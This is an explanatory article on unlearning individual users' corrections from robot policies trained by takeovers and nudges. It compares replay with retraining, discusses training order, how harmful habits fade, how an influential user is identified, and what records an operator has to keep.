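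Engineers correct real robots both by taking over and by nudging, and nudging has advantages. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, let a person push on a handle while the robot keeps working, which avoids the jolt of a sudden change of control. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, blend a person's commands with the policy's and train on the result. After five rounds, their robot scooped almonds in 50% of runs, compared with 15% after training on takeovers, and put a can in a cupboard in 70%, compared with 40%. On average, the experienced demonstrators contributed about half of the blended action.

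### The order of training

The obvious way to remove one person's corrections is to go back to the original policy and train it on everyone else's, mixed together in one pass. Pathak and Krishna call this retraining. They compare it with replay, which repeats the remaining sessions in their original order, with the same random seeds and the same mix in each batch.

With takeovers, replay ended 0.91 times the noise floor from the rerun on the delivery task and 0.90 times on the arm, as close as training noise allows. Retraining ended 1.30 times the floor away on the delivery task. (The floor for replay is slightly stricter, because replay repeats the sessions before the removed user's first one exactly.)

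To test whether the other users' reactions were the cause, they ran a control in which everyone corrected the original policy throughout, so no user saw what another had taught. Retraining still ended 1.30 times the noise floor away from the rerun. The table gives average distances from the rerun, in thousandths of an action unit for retraining and as a multiple of its noise floor for replay.

| Task | Correction | Retraining, normal deployment | Retraining, control | Replay, normal deployment |
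|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Takeover | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| Delivery | Nudge, α = 0.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.50 |
| Arm | Takeover | 7.0 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Arm | Nudge, α = 0.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.69 |

The differences are small. A distance of 3.8 thousandths is about 8% of the delivery robot's top speed of 0.05. Even the unedited robot, which kept all of the removed user's influence, was only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the rerun, so in some settings a method that did nothing would have looked nearly perfect. The conclusions rely on comparing methods seed by seed and on checking the robot's habits as well as its actions.

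Retraining fails with takeovers mainly because it loses the order of the sessions. Suppose a policy is a single number, the position where the robot puts an object down. It starts at 5, and each session moves it halfway to what the user wants. After B's corrections are removed, the remaining users are A, who wants 0, and C, who wants 10. Two rounds in the order A, C give 2.5, 6.25, 3.1 and 6.6, so the robot ends up closer to what C wants because C's session came last. Retraining on an even mixture of A's and C's corrections gives 5, which is closer to what A wants than the correct result of 6.6.

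The simulated robot showed the same bias. Whichever user was removed, retraining moved the robot towards the user who came first in each round. Reversing the order of users within each round changed the favoured user from A to C. Replaying the sessions in shuffled order also left the robot 0.44 noise floors farther from the rerun. Giving each session its weight from the original training didn't help, because those weights don't show which session came last.

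Training order matters in much larger models too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made them unlearn one of the datasets. The effect of unlearning on the models' accuracy at school mathematics varied by more than 20% between orders, and forgetting was generally slowest when the dataset had come last. The researchers tested gradient ascent and similar edits, so this isn't evidence that replay works at that size. But it does mean "the model trained on the same data without F" can describe several different models.

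### Why nudges are harder to undo

With nudges, the other users' reactions do matter. In the table, the control roughly halves retraining's error on both tasks when α is 0.3. Pathak and Krishna tried seven nudge strengths on the delivery task. For nudges of 20% to 60%, replay stayed farther from the rerun than noise can explain, and up to 45% it kept too many of the removed user's habits. Retraining removed no more of the user's influence than doing nothing. At 80% and above, where little of the robot's own action remains in each correction, replay worked again. It also reached the noise limit at 10%, perhaps because the robot learns little from such weak corrections.

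One possible repair is to rebuild each correction during replay by adding the logged nudge to the action that the replayed policy would choose. Ben's nudge was −0.016 − (−0.04) = +0.024. If the robot trained without Anna's corrections goes straight ahead, the rebuilt correction is +0.024, twice the correct +0.012. The nudge is too large because Ben was pushing against a robot that was going the wrong way.

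This rebuilding did worse than plain replay at every strength. The paper attributes that to the error just described, which is α times the difference between the two robots' actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because leaving the correction unchanged gives an error of (1 − α) times the same difference, which is larger whenever α is below 0.5. In the example, the error is 0.012 with rebuilding and 0.028 without it. Errors may build up during the replay, since each rebuilt correction helps train the policy used to rebuild the next one.

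Rebuilding with the action each user really wanted removed 43% to 64% of the error in the robot's habits for nudges of up to 30%, but it barely changed the distance between the robots' actions. Anna also affected where Ben stepped in, and no log contains the corrections he would have given in situations the robot never reached.

An operator who knows α can calculate what each user wanted as a_robot + (a − a_robot)/α, although Pathak and Krishna assume that the operator doesn't know this. In the example, the result is −0.04 + 0.024/0.3 = 0.04, which is what Ben wanted. In a system like Smith and colleagues', the person's command comes from a joystick-like device and software computes the blend, so an operator could store both the command and the blend. When someone pushes the arm by hand, there is no such command to store.

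Training only on the person's command would keep the robot's action out of the data. Smith and colleagues tried this on a simulated coffee-making task. After two rounds, the policy succeeded in 5% of runs, compared with 15% when it learned from the blend of command and action. After three rounds, the gap had narrowed to 23% against 27%.

Two other removal methods made the robot worse at its task. In the arm experiments with takeovers, gradient ascent lowered task success from 76% to 54%. Giving each user a separate adapter and then deleting one lowered it to 2%, because the adapters had learned to work together.

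A membership attack can also give false reassurance here. On the arm, with nudges, the attack detected the removed user's corrections slightly better than chance before removal (AUC 0.59). After retraining or replay, its accuracy fell to about chance (AUC 0.50 to 0.52), but both policies still acted more like the old robot than they should have. In the cup experiment, by contrast, the fault was repaired but the traces were still detectable.

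### How much should disappear

Whether replay has failed with nudges depends partly on what deletion should achieve. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) propose in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that deletion should leave everything as if the person had never supplied any data. The rerun without Anna applies that standard to a robot.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues consider this too strict for systems in which people respond to one another (*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, 2022). If Bob copies Alice's message on a public notice board and then Alice deletes hers, Bob's copy can stay. Their standard compares the system with one that receives everyone else's messages unchanged and nothing from Alice. By analogy, Ben's takeovers could stay even though he was reacting to Anna. It is less clear whether his nudges could, because only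 30% of each recorded action came from Ben. The rest came from the robot, and the operator would have to recompute that part without Anna's corrections.

### Letting the habit fade

The simplest response to a harmful user is to stop that person's sessions and let the others continue. In the tests on the arm, a robot corrected by A, B and H succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% for a robot that H had never corrected. Two more rounds of correction without H reduced harmful placements to 7% of attempts, compared with 15% for the robot that H had never corrected. For this fault, further correction therefore worked better than perfectly removing H's corrections would have.

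H's choice of gap persisted more, even when all the remaining users preferred the other gap. The table shows the share of trips on which the delivery robot used H's gap, minus the same share for a robot that had never been corrected by H.

| H's old corrections | At once | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the replay buffer | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
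| Deleted from the buffer | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With H's old corrections still in the buffer, the habit shrank to 15% of its initial size and stayed near there. Deleting them reduced it to 2%. A quarter of every batch comes from the buffer, so the robot keeps training on H's corrections until they are deleted. If H gave four of the first twelve sessions and each session supplied the same number of corrections, H's would make up about 8% of each batch at first and still between 3% and 4% after eight more rounds with two users.

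Deleting one person's corrections from a buffer takes almost no computation, provided that each correction is labelled with the name of the person who gave it. Deletion worked here because the remaining users kept correcting the habit those corrections had taught the robot whenever it appeared. When users noticed only 40% of the robot's mistakes, slightly more of the habit seemed to remain after four rounds, but with ten random seeds the difference could be chance.

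### Identifying the teacher

The operator has to know whose corrections caused the fault before removing them. Scores for individual demonstrations can be added up for each person, but many of these scores don't account for when the robot learned from an example. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that an influence function gives two identical examples the same score wherever they come in training. In a language model they studied, examples near the start and the end of training had the most effect.

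Replaying the log accounts for the order of the corrections. The operator leaves out one person at a time, replays the rest of the log, and measures how much the robot's behaviour changes. When one of three users was harmful, this method identified the harmful user as the most influential in 85% to 95% of runs.

Pathak and Krishna then tested six users with random preferences. They compared the ranking from replay with the true ranking, which they found by rerunning the deployment without each user. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, replay scored 0.25 with takeovers and 0.32 with nudges. Counting the corrections in which each user pushed the robot towards the behaviour scored 0.24 and 0.25. This is not significantly worse than replay, and it avoids the roughly 18,000 training steps that replay needed.

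Replay identified the most influential of the six users in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. It did better on the choice of gap (0.56) than on speed (about 0.1). Part of the problem may be that the true ranking comes from one noisy rerun per user. An operator could reasonably use such a log to investigate a suspected saboteur, but not to divide responsibility among six ordinary users.

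### What an operator would have to record

None of this is possible unless the operator starts keeping records before anything goes wrong.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Who gave each correction | To leave out one person's corrections, or delete them from the buffer |
| The order of the sessions and updates | To replay the rest in sequence |
| Random seeds, training settings and the contents of each batch | To reproduce each update |
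| The robot's intended action, the person's command and the strength of the blend | To rebuild nudges |
| Copies of the policy from before each session | To shorten the replay |

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that such records can be enough to remove examples from a large model. The log held the order of the examples and, for each small batch, a random seed, the learning rate and the position in the sequence of updates. Replaying a language model's training without a random 5% of the examples produced exactly the same 2.8 billion weights as a separate run that also left them out. Both runs needed the same software and hardware. The fixed part of the log takes only 32 bytes per small batch, but if the examples to be removed are scattered through the training data, the operator may have to replay nearly all of the training.

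The amount of training a robot must repeat depends on the order of its users' sessions. Suppose users A, B and C take turns for twelve sessions, and the operator then removes B's corrections. Only A's first session came before B's first, so the robot must repeat the seven later sessions of A and C. If each user had instead completed all their sessions in one block, with C last, removing C's corrections would need no retraining, because the copy saved before C's first session contains only A's and B's corrections.

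When a robot keeps learning while it works, it is harder to record whose corrections it learned from. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) update a two-armed robot's policy during use and label each action as a person's or the policy's. If several people correct the robot, that label doesn't show which of them acted. The policy also learns from its own actions in successful attempts. If one person's corrections shaped the policy, those actions reflect that person's influence but are labelled as the policy's.

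In a fleet, the influence of one person's corrections could spread much further. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 robots that improve one shared policy from their own runs and from human interventions. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots first learn from people and then only from their own successful runs. Habits that make the robots fail should tend to disappear, but a harmless preference, such as a choice of gap, could pass from one set of recordings to the next long after the operator had deleted the corrections that started it. To trace it, the operator would also have to record which version of the policy produced each run.

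The log is also a privacy risk because it contains everything the person did. Pathak and Krishna advise deleting it once the replay is finished, along with every copy of the policy saved after the person's first session.

### Small policies and scripted users

The policies in these experiments are small networks that receive a few numbers, such as positions, instead of camera images. Pathak and Krishna did not test whether a larger policy might keep traces of a person that don't show in its behaviour. Their arm also learned rather badly from corrections, with its success rate falling from 92% before any corrections to 60% after corrections by users who meant well.

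The scripted users are perfectly consistent and always nudge with the same strength, but real people change their minds and may take over one day and nudge the next. In Smith and colleagues' system, the strength of the blend also changes from moment to moment, depending partly on how closely the person and the policy agree, so what Anna taught the robot would affect how much of Ben's command it follows.

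With real people, there is also no rerun to compare a replayed policy with, so an operator could check it only by watching what the robot does, for example by counting how often it still goes through the low gap.
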